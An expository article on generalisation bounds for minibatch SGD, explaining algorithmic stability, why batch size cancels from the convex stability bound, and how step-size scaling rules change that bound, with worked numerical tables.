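# How batch size enters generalisation bounds for trained neural networks

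## Batch size, the generalisation gap and algorithmic stability

A neural network is trained in many small steps. At each step, the training algorithm takes a batch of training examples, computes for each one the direction to move the network's parameters to reduce the error on that example, and moves them in the average of those directions. The batch size is the number of examples in the batch, which can range from one to the whole training set. Large batches suit parallel hardware because many machines can work on one batch in parallel. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data.

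Practitioners have long held that models trained with small batches generalise better than models trained with large ones. The usual explanation is that a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and that this noise keeps training away from solutions where a slight change in the parameters ruins the fit. The theoretical question is whether batch size appears in the generalisation bounds that can be proved for these networks and, if so, whether the bounds improve or worsen as the batch shrinks.

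### The minibatch update

Let the training set S consist of n examples z₁, …, zₙ, independent draws from an unknown distribution. The vector w holds the parameters of the model, and the loss f(w; z) is a nonnegative number that is small when the model handles example z well. Two averages of the loss matter:

F_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(w; zᵢ), the training loss,

F(w) = E[f(w; z)], the expected loss on a new example z.

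Nobody can compute F, since the distribution is unknown, so training works on F_S instead. The gradient ∇f(w; z) lists the slopes of the loss in every parameter and points uphill. Minibatch stochastic gradient descent (minibatch SGD), in the form that Lei, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Stability and Generalization for Minibatch SGD and Local SGD*, analyse, picks b examples zₜ₁, …, zₜ_b at random at step t and moves downhill:

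wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/b) Σⱼ ∇f(wₜ; zₜⱼ), with j running from 1 to b.

The batch size is b, and η is the step size, or learning rate, written ηₜ when it changes during training. Setting b = 1 gives SGD in its original form. Lei and colleagues sample with replacement, so the same example can appear more than once in a batch. Even b = n is therefore not quite full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example exactly once per step. The common alternative is to shuffle the data and go through it in order. For b = 1, the proofs in *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) cover both sampling methods.

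An epoch is one pass over the n examples. Training for E epochs with batch size b takes T = En/b updates. With 50,000 images and ten epochs, a batch size of 50 gives 10,000 updates, while a batch size of 5,000 gives 100. Changing b while keeping E fixed therefore also changes the number of parameter updates.

### Gradient noise, the noise scale and sharpness

Suppose a model has one parameter and four training examples, whose gradients at the current point are −2, 0, 4 and 6. The full gradient is their mean, 2. A batch of one can have a gradient of −2, which would move the parameter in the opposite direction to a full-gradient step. The gradient noise is the difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient. It averages to zero, and for batch size b = 1 its variance is (16 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 10. If the examples in a batch are drawn independently, the variance is 5 for b = 2 and 2.5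 for b = 4.

Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, state this as a general rule for gradients with many components. Under sampling with replacement, the covariance of the noise is exactly 1/b times that of a single example. Without replacement, the factor is (n − b)/(b(n − 1)), which gives a variance of 10/3 for a batch of two in the example and zero for a batch of four, which contains every data point. The two formulas nearly agree when the batch is much smaller than the data set.

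The effect of this noise on the parameters also depends on the step size η. If σ² is the variance for one example, each update adds noise of variance η²σ²/b to the parameters. When the step sizes add up to τ, there are τ/η updates, and if the noise is independent across updates and σ² is constant, the variances sum to τσ² · η/b. The ratio η/b is called the noise scale. Doubling both the batch size and the step size leaves it unchanged, which is the reasoning behind linear scaling.

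Sharpness describes how fast the training loss rises around a solution. A common measure is the largest eigenvalue λ of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F_S. At a minimum, a shift of length δ in the worst direction raises the loss by about λδ²/2. A minimum is flat when λ is small.

### The gap is not the test error

The generalisation gap of a trained model w is F(w) − F_S(w). The optimisation error is the amount by which F_S(w) exceeds its minimum. Test error is the model's error on held-out data. It estimates F(w) itself or, for a classifier, often the share of wrong answers, for which the loss is a proxy.

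Write A(S) for the model that algorithm A returns on data S, and w* for the best model in the class, the one with the lowest expected loss. The excess risk is F(A(S)) − F(w*), and Lei and colleagues split its average as follows:

E[F(A(S)) − F(w*)] = E[F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] + E[F_S(A(S)) − F_S(w*)].

The first term on the right is the expected gap. Lei and colleagues call the second term the optimisation error. It is never larger than the optimisation error defined above, because w* need not minimise the training loss. It can be negative when training fits the data better than w* does. The identity requires only that E[F_S(w*)] = F(w*), which holds because w* does not depend on the sample.

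A hypothetical example shows why the split matters. Suppose two runs each train for ten epochs on the same 50,000 images with the same step size, and the best possible model has an expected loss of 0.30.

| Batch size | Updates | Training loss | Expected loss on new data | Gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

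The large batch cuts the gap by two thirds but gives the worse model, because the model has not trained for long enough to overfit or to learn much. At the extreme, a network left at its random initial parameters has an expected gap of exactly zero. A theorem about the gap alone is therefore compatible with the practitioners' claim whether or not the gap shrinks as b grows. Testing the claim also requires the training error.

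### Algorithmic stability

Stability analysis bounds the generalisation gap using how much the training algorithm's output changes when one training example changes. Bounds based on the number of different functions a network could represent are often useless for modern networks, because they can represent so many.

The idea goes back to work on local learning rules in the 1970s. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, gave it the strong form now in general use, uniform stability. Their definition removes an example from the training set and applies to algorithms without randomness. If removal changes the loss at any point by at most some amount, replacement changes it by at most twice that. Hardt and colleagues adapted the definition to randomised algorithms such as SGD. An algorithm A is ε-uniformly stable if, for all training sets S and S′ of size n that differ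 in at most one example, and for every test example z,

E_A[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε,

where the expectation runs over the algorithm's own random choices only. The data sets and the test example are the worst possible ones.

Two toy algorithms show how much ε can vary. The first returns the average of n numbers between 0 and 1, and its loss is the distance between that average and a new number. Replacing one of the n numbers moves the average by at most 1/n, so ε is at most 1/n. The second is a lookup table with loss 0 on every example it has stored and loss 1 on everything else. Removing a stored example raises the loss on that example from 0 to 1, so ε = 1 however large n is.

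A short proof shows that stability bounds the expected gap. Let z′₁, …, z′ₙ be a second, independent sample from the same distribution, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′ᵢ.

1. The model A(S) has never seen z′ᵢ, so z′ᵢ serves as a fresh test example: E[F(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[f(A(S); z′ᵢ)].
2. The expected training loss is E[F_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[f(A(S); zᵢ)]. Since zᵢ and z′ᵢ come from the same distribution, exchanging their names changes no expectation. The exchange turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾, which gives (1/n) Σᵢ E[f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ)].
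3. Subtracting the second line from the first, E[F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[f(A(S); z′ᵢ) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ)].

Each term on the right compares two models whose training sets differ in one example, so uniform stability bounds each term, and therefore the expected gap, by ε. Swapping S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ shows that the expected gap is also at least −ε. This result is Theorem 2.2 of Hardt and colleagues, and its core already appears in a lemma of Bousquet and Elisseeff.

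The third line is an equality, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls its right-hand side the average stability of the algorithm. On-average stability is therefore the expected gap, rewritten as a sensitivity. The argument doesn't require a convex loss, a small network or any particular batch size. The only difficulty is bounding the right-hand side for a given algorithm. Uniform stability makes that easier to reason about, though Zhao notes that a condition over all data sets and all test points may be too strong for large nonconvex models. For bounded losses, uniform stability also gives bounds that hold with high probability for the one training set at hand, whereas average stability controls only the mean over random training sets.

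A second kind of average compares the parameters instead of the losses. Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, introduced on-average model stability, which measures how far the parameter vector moves, on average over the n possible replacements. In its squared version, ε² is an upper bound on the average of ‖A(S) − A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)‖². Suppose gradients change at a rate of at most β (the smoothness condition defined below). Lei and colleagues then have a bound with a free constant, and the best choice of that constant gives

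expected gap ≤ βε²/2 + ε · √(2β · E[F_S(A(S))]).

When the training loss is close to zero, as it often is for large networks, the second term nearly vanishes and the bound falls from order ε to order ε². A uniform-stability bound of size ε stays the same however well the model fits its data.

### What the proofs assume about the loss

To bound ε for SGD, Hardt and colleagues imagine two runs side by side, one on S and one on S′, with the same starting point and the same random choices of example. They then track the distance between the two parameter vectors. Three conditions on the loss control that distance:

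- **Lipschitz**: |f(w; z) − f(w′; z)| ≤ G‖w − w′‖, so no gradient is longer than G. This limits how far the changed example can push the runs apart in one step, and it converts a distance between parameters into a difference in loss.
- **Smooth**: ‖∇f(w; z) − ∇f(w′; z)‖ ≤ β‖w − w′‖. Nearby models have similar gradients.
- **Convex**: the loss lies on or above each of its tangents, so that it has no separate valleys.

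Convexity matters most on the ordinary steps, when both runs use the same example. For a smooth convex loss and η ≤ 2/β, such a step never increases the distance between the runs. Without convexity, it can multiply the distance by as much as 1 + ηβ. With η = 0.01 and β = 10, that is a factor of 1.1 per step, so after a hundred steps the proof has to allow for a distance almost 14,000 times as large. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) explains that nonconvex proofs usually let the step size fall like 1/t to keep the product of these factors from growing exponentially. Practitioners rarely use this schedule because it trains so slowly. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, steps that fell like 1/√t trained faster and ended with better accuracy.

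Real networks break all three conditions if w may range over the whole parameter space. Even a network with two weights, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, breaks them when it learns to map 1 to 1 under the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The loss is zero at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1) but ½ at the midpoint (0, 0), so it is not convex. The slope in w₁ is (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ and the curvature in that direction is w₂², and both are unbounded. *Recent Advances in Non-convex Smoothness Conditions* (2024) cites proofs that smoothness also fails for one-dimensional feed-forward networks with three hidden layers and for recurrent ones with three time steps. In networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, the gradient also jumps where a unit's input crosses zero. Ma and colleagues therefore require only approximate smoothness.

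Conditions that fail over the whole parameter space may still hold in the region that training visits. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) measured smoothness during the training of several models, including image classifiers and the language model BERT, and in every experiment the values appeared to stay below some ceiling. They also rose as the learning rate fell, which is a problem for a condition like η ≤ 2/β that treats β as a fixed property of the problem. On this evidence, the Lipschitz and smoothness conditions perhaps describe the region that a run visits tolerably well. Convexity does not, so a theorem that needs it covers models such as logistic regression and applies to deep networks only by analogy.

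### Two other things called stability

The literature on batch size uses the same word for two properties that have no direct connection with replacing a training example.

Dynamical stability concerns whether SGD stays near a minimum once it gets there. For full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η on the curve λw²/2, each update multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, so the iterates settle only if the sharpness λ is below 2/η. Random batches lower that limit by an amount that depends on the batch size and the covariance of the gradient noise, according to earlier work by Wu and colleagues described in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025). *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) defines stability formally for networks that can fit their data perfectly. A minimum is stable if, for every neighbourhood of it within the set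 of minima, SGD has a positive probability of converging into that neighbourhood from a set of starting points with positive volume.

The other property is low variation between repeated runs on identical data. Guo and colleagues trained a small network on 800 points from two interlocking crescents, 20 times for each of seven batch sizes from 4 to 800. Every run started from the same initial parameters and lasted 3,000 updates, which meant 15 passes through the data at the smallest batch size and 3,000 at the largest. The spread of the final outputs fell steadily as b grew and was close to zero at b = 800. This result can't be used to infer anything about the generalisation gap, because full-batch gradient descent from a fixed starting point returns the same model every time, and that model may still depend heavily on a single example.

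A larger batch is more stable in two senses: it makes repeated runs more alike, and it lets SGD settle in sharper minima. Practitioners credit small batches with better generalisation because they are dynamically less stable around sharp minima. Bounds based on algorithmic stability can also get worse as the batch size b grows. *Unveiling the Power of Multiple Gossip Steps* (2025) derives a bound on the generalisation gap that rises with b for decentralised SGD, in which many machines train copies of a model and average them with their neighbours' copies. It attributes the rise to the fact that a batch of b examples includes the changed one with probability b/n instead of 1/n. But the changed example then supplies only one of the b gradients in the average, so a stability proof has to account for both its higher chance of being sampled and its smaller weight.

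## Smooth convex losses: why the batch size cancels

A larger batch is more likely to include the changed example but gives it less weight. For smooth convex losses, these two effects cancel exactly in the average distance between the two runs. The standard bound on the generalisation gap is therefore the same for a batch of one as for the whole training set, if the step size and number of steps stay the same.

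### Batches of one

Hardt and colleagues prove the bound for b = 1 by comparing two runs, one on S and one on S′, that share a starting point and all random draws. S and S′ differ only at position i. The distance between the runs, δₜ = ‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖, is zero at the start.

The two runs share their draws only for the sake of the proof. Uniform stability compares the average loss of A(S) with the average loss of A(S′), and each average depends on only one run, so the proof can pair the runs in any way that keeps the distance small. With shared draws, the two runs are identical until position i is first drawn.

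With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both data sets contain. Let g be the difference between the two runs' gradients on that example. Then

δₜ₊₁² = δₜ² − 2η⟨g, wₜ − w′ₜ⟩ + η²‖g‖².

For a convex loss with smoothness constant β, the inner product is at least ‖g‖²/β, so

δₜ₊₁² ≤ δₜ² − η(2/β − η)‖g‖².

If η ≤ 2/β, the right-hand side is at most δₜ², so such a step never increases the distance between the runs. For example, with the one-dimensional loss λw²/2, where 0 ≤ λ ≤ β, a step multiplies the distance by |1 − ηλ|, which is at most 1.

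The step uses position i with probability 1/n. No gradient is longer than G, so each run moves by at most ηG. The distance between the two runs therefore grows by at most 2ηG, even if they move in opposite directions.

Putting the two cases together gives the growth recursion:

E[δₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 − 1/n) E[δₜ] + (1/n)(E[δₜ] + 2ηₜG) = E[δₜ] + 2ηₜG/n.

Summing over T steps bounds the expected final distance by (2G/n) Σ ηₜ. The Lipschitz condition turns distance into a difference in loss at the cost of another factor of G:

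ε ≤ (2G²/n) Σ ηₜ.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in this bound. The bound is proportional to the sum of the step sizes, so at a constant step size, half as many steps give half the bound. Hardt and colleagues also show that returning the average of all the parameter vectors visited, instead of the last one, halves the bound.

### Batches of any size

Now suppose that each step averages b gradients. Lei and colleagues draw the batch with replacement, so position i can appear more than once and the two-case argument no longer works. Instead, they count the number of times, αₜ, that position i appears in the batch at step t. This count follows a binomial distribution with b trials and success probability 1/n, so its mean is b/n.

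The other examples in the batch are the same for both runs. Their weights add up to at most 1, so their weighted average loss is still convex and smooth with constant β, and a step on it can't increase the distance. The changed example enters with weight αₜ/b. Hence

δₜ₊₁ ≤ δₜ + (η/b) · αₜ · 2G.

On average the added distance is (η/b) · (b/n) · 2G = 2ηG/n, exactly as for b = 1. The rest of the proof goes through unchanged and gives ε ≤ (2G²/n) Σ ηₜ for every b. (The formula that Lei and colleagues print for uniform stability has G in place of G², but their own steps lead to the square.)

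In this example, n = 50,000, G = 1, the step size is constant at η = 0.01, and training runs for T = 1,000 steps. The proof requires η ≤ 2/β, so β can be at most 200.

| Batch size | Expected appearances of the changed example | Largest push per appearance (2ηG/b) | Bound on the expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.000004 | 0.0004 |
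| 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.0000004 | 0.0004 |

Because G = 1, the bound on the generalisation gap is also 0.0004 in every row. Each step can move the parameters by at most ηG whatever the batch size, and each example in a larger batch contributes a smaller share of that movement. The bound is therefore the same for b = 1 and b = 50,000, even though a thousand steps use at most 2% of the data in the first case and process as many examples as a thousand epochs in the second.

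The comparison holds T and η fixed. In practice both often change with b, and the bound changes with them.

### Schedules without randomness

The argument so far relies on random sampling to give the changed example an average share of the steps. *Select without Fear* (Nikolakakis, Karbasi and Kalogerias, 2023) shows that no randomness is necessary. Its theorem covers any rule that picks b distinct positions at each step independently of the data: ordinary minibatch sampling, shuffling once or before every epoch, going through the examples in a fixed order, and full-batch gradient descent. The batch size may change during training. The theorem does not cover a rule that picks the examples with the highest current loss, because that choice depends on the data.

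Their proof replaces probability with counting. Fix the entire sequence of batches in advance. There are n ways to replace one training example, and at any step exactly b of them affect the current batch. Each of these b replacements adds at most 2ηG/b to the distance between the runs, and the other n − b add nothing. The average over all n replacements is therefore at most

(1/n) · b · (2ηG/b) = 2ηG/n.

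The sum over T steps again gives a bound of (2G²/n) Σ ηₜ on the expected gap, for step sizes below 2/β.

This proof uses on-average stability because it averages over the position of the replaced example, whereas uniform stability takes the worst position. Taking the worst position doesn't loosen the bound under random sampling, which treats all positions alike, but it can under a fixed schedule, where one position can have much more influence than the others. Nikolakakis and colleagues show this with the round-robin method, which visits the examples in the same order in every epoch.

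In one example, z is a list of d numbers, each −1 or +1, and the loss is f(w; z) = Σₖ wₖzₖ. The gradient is z for every w, so each step subtracts ηz. The step size shrinks during each epoch and returns to η₁ at the start of the next, so the first example in the order always gets the largest step. Flipping all d of its entries shifts every parameter by 2Kη₁ over K epochs, which changes the loss by 2Kdη₁ on a test example with matching signs. This is the uniform stability constant, and it doesn't shrink as the data set grows. On-average stability gives (2d/n) Σ ηₜ instead.

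If the step size falls like η₁/t within each epoch and n = 50,000, the step sizes in one epoch add up to about 11.4η₁, and the on-average bound is about 4,400 times smaller than the uniform one. The gap disappears with a constant step size η and complete epochs, because training then treats every example equally and both notions of stability give 2Kdη. This value does not fall with n, since a larger data set also means more steps per epoch.

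### Whether a better schedule could exist

An upper bound that is the same for all batch sizes could still hide real differences, if the bound were loose for some of them. Nikolakakis and colleagues therefore construct a smooth convex problem on which every schedule in their class, with step sizes up to 1/β, has an expected gap of at least

(G²/2n) Σ ηₜ.

This is a quarter of the upper bound. In the worked case, the largest gap a smooth convex problem can produce is between 0.0001 and 0.0004 for every batch size.

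A simplified version of their construction shows why the schedule makes no difference. Let each example be a fair coin flip, z = −1 or z = +1, and let the loss be f(w; z) = wz. This loss can be negative, which the Lipschitz argument allows. The expected loss on new data is zero for every w, so there is nothing to learn. Each training step subtracts η times the batch average from w, so w drifts in the direction opposite to the more common sign in the sample, and the training loss still falls below zero.

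The size of this effect depends on how strongly a batch average correlates with the average of the whole sample. Each of the b examples in the batch has weight 1/b in the batch average and 1/n in the sample average, so the expected product of the two averages is b · (1/b) · (1/n) = 1/n. The expected gap is therefore exactly (1/n) Σ ηₜ, or 0.0002 in the worked case, so the batch size cancels in the gap itself as well as in the bound. The full construction uses several coordinates, one with a curved loss, and its formula for the gap also has no b.

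Nikolakakis and colleagues describe all these schedules as optimal, meaning that no schedule has a better worst-case guarantee over all smooth convex problems, up to a constant factor. On a particular problem, the gap may still vary with b while staying below the shared bound. In the coin-flip example, every data point's loss has the same curvature, zero, so the extra scatter that small batches give the parameters averages out of the gap. In linear regression, the curvature differs between data points, so the scatter need not average out.

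They conclude that, for this class of losses, the schedule matters mainly through the optimisation error, so optimisation guarantees are enough to choose one. With T and η fixed, a larger batch gives a less noisy gradient at each step, which normally helps optimisation. In this theory, small batches have no generalisation advantage to offset this, though they need less computation per step.

Earlier papers had already proved lower bounds on uniform stability, both for SGD and for full-batch gradient descent. For b = 1, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, built a convex loss and a pair of data sets for which ε is at least proportional to the sum of the step sizes divided by n, so the bound of Hardt and colleagues can't improve in either T or n without further assumptions. In their quadratic example, the changed data point pushes the runs apart along a direction with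 curvature λ, and the expected distance obeys

E[δₜ₊₁] = (1 − ηλ) E[δₜ] + (η/n)‖x − x′‖,

where x and x′ are the inputs of the original and the replacement. If λ is close to zero, nothing pulls the runs back together and the pushes accumulate. A large uniform stability constant doesn't prove that the gap is large, however, as the round-robin example makes clear. The lower bound of Nikolakakis and colleagues is stronger in this respect because it applies to the gap directly. Zhang and colleagues themselves remark that steady deterioration with more steps, which the convex bound permits, isn't common in practice.

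### Where the batch size survives: the second moment

Small batches concentrate the divergence between the two final models in a few runs, even though the bound on the mean distance is the same as for large batches. In the worked case with b = 1, the changed example never comes up in about 98% of runs, and the two models are identical. In the remaining 2% they can be 0.02 apart, or occasionally more. With b = 5,000, the changed example appears about 100 times in a typical run, and the distance is at most about 0.0004 almost every time.

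This matters for the bounds that improve when the training loss is small, since they depend on the average squared distance. Lei and colleagues bound that quantity for minibatch SGD. If gradients are at most G long and the step size is constant, the calculation is short. Let N be the total number of appearances of the changed example in T steps. It has a binomial distribution with Tb trials and success probability 1/n, so its mean is Tb/n and its variance is at most Tb/n. Since δ ≤ 2ηGN/b at the end of training,

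E[δ²] ≤ (4η²G²/b²) · (T²b²/n² + Tb/n) = 4G² · (T²η²/n² + Tη²/(nb)).

Taking the square root gives a bound of

2G · (Tη/n + √T·η/√(nb)).

Lei and colleagues summarise their result in this form, apart from the constant. The term Tη/n has no b because it comes from the mean of N. The term √T·η/√(nb) comes from the variance and falls as the batch grows.

Their actual theorem doesn't need the Lipschitz condition. For a nonnegative smooth loss, the squared length of a gradient is at most 2β times the loss itself, so the training loss can take the place of G. The average distance is then at most

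(2/n) Σ ηₜ √(2β · E[F_S(wₜ)]).

This formula doesn't contain the batch size either, but the batch size can still affect its value indirectly by changing how fast the training loss falls. The squared-distance bound contains the training loss in a similar way.

The paper's proof splits αₜ into its mean, b/n, and a random remainder. Remainders from different steps are uncorrelated even after multiplication by the gradient differences, so their contribution to the squared distance grows in proportion to T instead of T². Extending the authors' earlier one-example argument directly to batches would lose this benefit and give a squared distance of order T²η²/(nb), which is larger than the squared mean term by a factor of n/b.

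How much the variance term matters depends on the number of epochs E = Tb/n. Dividing it by the mean term gives

(√T·η/√(nb)) / (Tη/n) = √(n/(Tb)) = 1/√E.

The two terms are equal after exactly one epoch. Before that the variance term is larger, and afterwards the mean term is. In the worked case, with the factor 2G included:

| Batch size | Epochs in 1,000 steps | Mean term | Variance term |
|---|---|---|---|
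| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0028 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.0004 | 0.00004 |

Once a run has completed an epoch, increasing b at the same T can reduce the sum of the two terms by at most half. After 100 epochs, it can reduce the sum by at most about 9%.

The variance term also depends on sampling with replacement. If training shuffles the data and goes through it in order, every example appears exactly E times in E complete epochs. With a constant step size, the distance is then at most 2ηGE/b = 2ηGT/n in every run, so the bound needs no variance term. Since shuffling is common practice, the variance term's dependence on b has little relevance to most networks trained for several epochs.

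### Strongly convex losses

A loss is γ-strongly convex if it remains convex after subtracting γ‖w‖²/2, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ in every direction. Weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖² to the training loss, gives any convex loss this property. It changes the stability argument in one place. An ordinary step now pulls the two runs together, and for η ≤ 1/β it multiplies their distance by at most 1 − ηγ. For b = 1, Hardt and colleagues obtain

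E[δₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 − ηγ) E[δₜ] + 2ηG/n.

The pull grows with the distance while the push stays constant, so the bound on the distance stops growing where the two balance, at 2G/(γn). The stability bound is therefore

ε ≤ 2G²/(γn),

however long training lasts. The step size has cancelled as well. With n = 50,000, G = 1 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 0.004. The ordinary convex bound reaches this value after 10,000 steps of size 0.01 and then continues to grow.

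The gradients of a strongly convex loss grow without limit far from its minimum, so no constant G bounds them everywhere. Hardt and colleagues move the parameters back into a bounded region after any step that leaves it, and take G to be the length of the longest gradient in that region. Nikolakakis and colleagues instead bound the gradients along every path that training could follow.

For larger batches, the average push is still 2ηG/n by the same cancellation. Nikolakakis and colleagues prove an upper bound of 4G²/(γn) on the expected gap for every schedule that doesn't depend on the data. Their lower bound of G²/(32γn) holds for constant step sizes in a certain range when there are enough parameters. The bounds differ by a factor of 128, a much looser match than in the convex case, but both fall like 1/(γn) and neither contains b. Zhang and colleagues show that, for b = 1, uniform stability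 can't improve on this rate.

The squared distance is again different. In the bound that Lei and colleagues derive for it, the variance part divided by the mean part is ηγn/(2b) at every step when η is constant, so the ratio depends explicitly on the noise scale η/b. With η = γ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the ratio is 2.5 for b = 1 and 0.05 for b = 50. Training for more epochs doesn't reduce it, because the pull towards the minimum gradually erases the effect of old steps while each new appearance of the changed example adds variance. Lei and colleagues conclude that increasing the batch size improves stability. A larger noise scale weakens their guarantee, which is the opposite of what practitioners' usual explanation would suggest.

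### Why shared draws give gradient noise no credit

Gradient noise comes mostly from the n − 1 examples that the two data sets share. Because both runs use the same draws, they process these examples at the same steps. The proof uses only the fact that, for a convex loss, such steps don't increase the distance between them, so noise in these steps doesn't affect the bound. The only remaining randomness is in when the changed example is drawn, which can widen the spread of the distance but can't reduce its mean.

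The proof therefore measures how far apart paired runs end, but not how widely the final models scatter from one pair to the next. Suppose that paired runs always end 0.0004 apart. Full-batch gradient descent from a fixed starting point produces no scatter, so anyone who knew both data sets could tell which one produced the final model. If random batches scattered the final models smoothly over a distance of about 1, the same observer could do little better than guess. The individual example would have a much less detectable effect, but the shared-draws bound would be the same in both cases. Proofs that compare the two distributions of final models, instead of paired runs, can account for the scatter.

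These theorems also cannot be used to test the idea that noise steers training towards flatter minima, because a convex loss has no separate valleys that training could end up in.

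## What is held fixed when the batch grows: steps, epochs or step size

The batch size cancels from the convex bound, (2G²/n) Σ ηₜ, when the number of steps and the step size stay the same. People who enlarge the batch usually keep the number of epochs fixed, so they take fewer steps, and they often raise the step size to compensate. Since the bound is proportional to the sum of the step sizes, a larger batch can lower it, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the number of steps and the step size change.

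### Five ways to enlarge a batch

As before, n = 50,000 and G = 1. The starting run lasts ten epochs, with b = 50 and a constant step size of 0.01. The table shows what happens to the bound on the generalisation gap when the batch grows a hundredfold.

| Comparison | Batch size | Step size | Steps | Epochs | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.004 |
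| Same epochs, same step size | 5,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 0.00004 |
| Same epochs, square-root scaling | 5,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.0004 |
| Same epochs, linear scaling | 5,000 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.004 |
| Same steps, same step size | 5,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.004 |
| Same steps, square-root scaling | 5,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.04 |

The same theorem therefore gives an upper bound on the generalisation gap that is a hundred times smaller, unchanged or ten times larger, depending on what is held fixed as the batch grows.

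For a fixed number of epochs E, T = En/b, so the bound becomes 2G²E · η/b. The ratio η/b appears here because it is the weight of one example in an update, not because it is also the noise scale of the gradients.

Linear scaling works only while the step size satisfies the theorem's condition, η ≤ 2/β. In the table, linear scaling needs a step size of 1, so β can be at most 2. If β is 20, the step size can be at most 0.1, which linear scaling from the starting point reaches at b = 500. For larger batches the step size has to stay at 0.1, and for a fixed number of epochs the bound then falls in proportion to 1/b. The limit of 2/β isn't just a weakness of the proof, since gradient descent on βw²/2 stops converging at the same step size.

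### Where the two scaling rules come from

Averaging divides each example's gradient by b. Multiplying the step size by b restores the weight the example would have had in its own update, as *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) explains. This scaling is also justified because it keeps the noise scale η/b the same. Goyal and colleagues popularised this rule, called linear scaling, for SGD in 2017 with an informal argument. According to *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), later papers showed that the rule preserves an approximation of SGD by a stochastic differential equation, a continuous process with random noise.

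Square-root scaling multiplies the step size by √k when the batch grows by a factor of k. This keeps the noise variance of a single update, η²σ²/b, constant, which is the reason *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) gives for using it. According to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), Krizhevsky proposed it for SGD before the linear rule became popular. If the number of steps is fixed, the total noise variance also stays constant. Fixing the number of epochs instead cuts the number of updates by a factor of k, so the total noise and the bound on the generalisation gap both shrink.

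Today square-root scaling is mostly a rule for Adam and similar optimisers, which divide each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. When noise dominates the gradient, that size is proportional to 1/√b, so the division already makes the step √k times larger when the batch grows by a factor of k. Raising the nominal step size by another √k gives a factor of k in total, so in this regime square-root scaling for Adam does much the same as linear scaling for SGD. The square-root rows of the table are for plain SGD and are not predictions about Adam. Measurements on networks in *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) roughly support the rule for Adam. For a fixed amount of data, the best learning rate grew as the batch size to the power 0.62 ± 0.05.

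### Why a smaller bound can go with a worse model

The smallest bound in the table comes from a run of only 100 small steps, so the calculation must also include the optimisation error.

Zhao, Xie and Li (2020), in *Stagewise Enlargement of Batch Size for SGD-based Learning*, prove a bound on it that contains the batch size. For a convex loss and η ≤ 1/(2β), the expected optimisation error of a parameter vector picked at random from those the run visits is at most

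D²/(ηT) + ησ²/b,

where D is the distance from the starting point to the minimum of the training loss. The term D²/(ηT) falls as training goes on. The term ησ²/b is a floor that comes from gradient noise, and more steps don't lower it.

Let D = σ = 1 and β = 0.5, which just permits a step size of 1. The excess risk is at most the sum of the two bounds:

| Comparison | Bound on the gap | Bound on the optimisation error | Sum |
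|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, b = 50 | 0.004 | 0.0102 | 0.0142 |
| Same epochs, same step size | 0.00004 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Same epochs, square-root scaling | 0.0004 | 0.1000 | 0.1004 |
| Same epochs, linear scaling | 0.004 | 0.0102 | 0.0142 |
| Same steps, same step size | 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.0140 |

In this example even an untrained model has an optimisation error of at most 0.25, so a bound of 1 on that error is uninformative. The run with the smallest bound on the generalisation gap also has the largest bound on the model's overall error.

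If the noise term is small, both bounds depend mainly on the sum of the step sizes, τ = ηT. As τ grows, the optimisation error falls like D²/τ and the stability bound rises like 2G²τ/n. Their sum is smallest at τ = D√n/(√2 · G), which is about 158 here and gives a sum of about 0.0126. The starting point, with τ = 100, is already close to this minimum. The minimum falls like 1/√n as the data set grows, and Lei and colleagues cite a proof that, for smooth convex problems in general, the sum of uniform stability and optimisation error can't be of smaller order than this.

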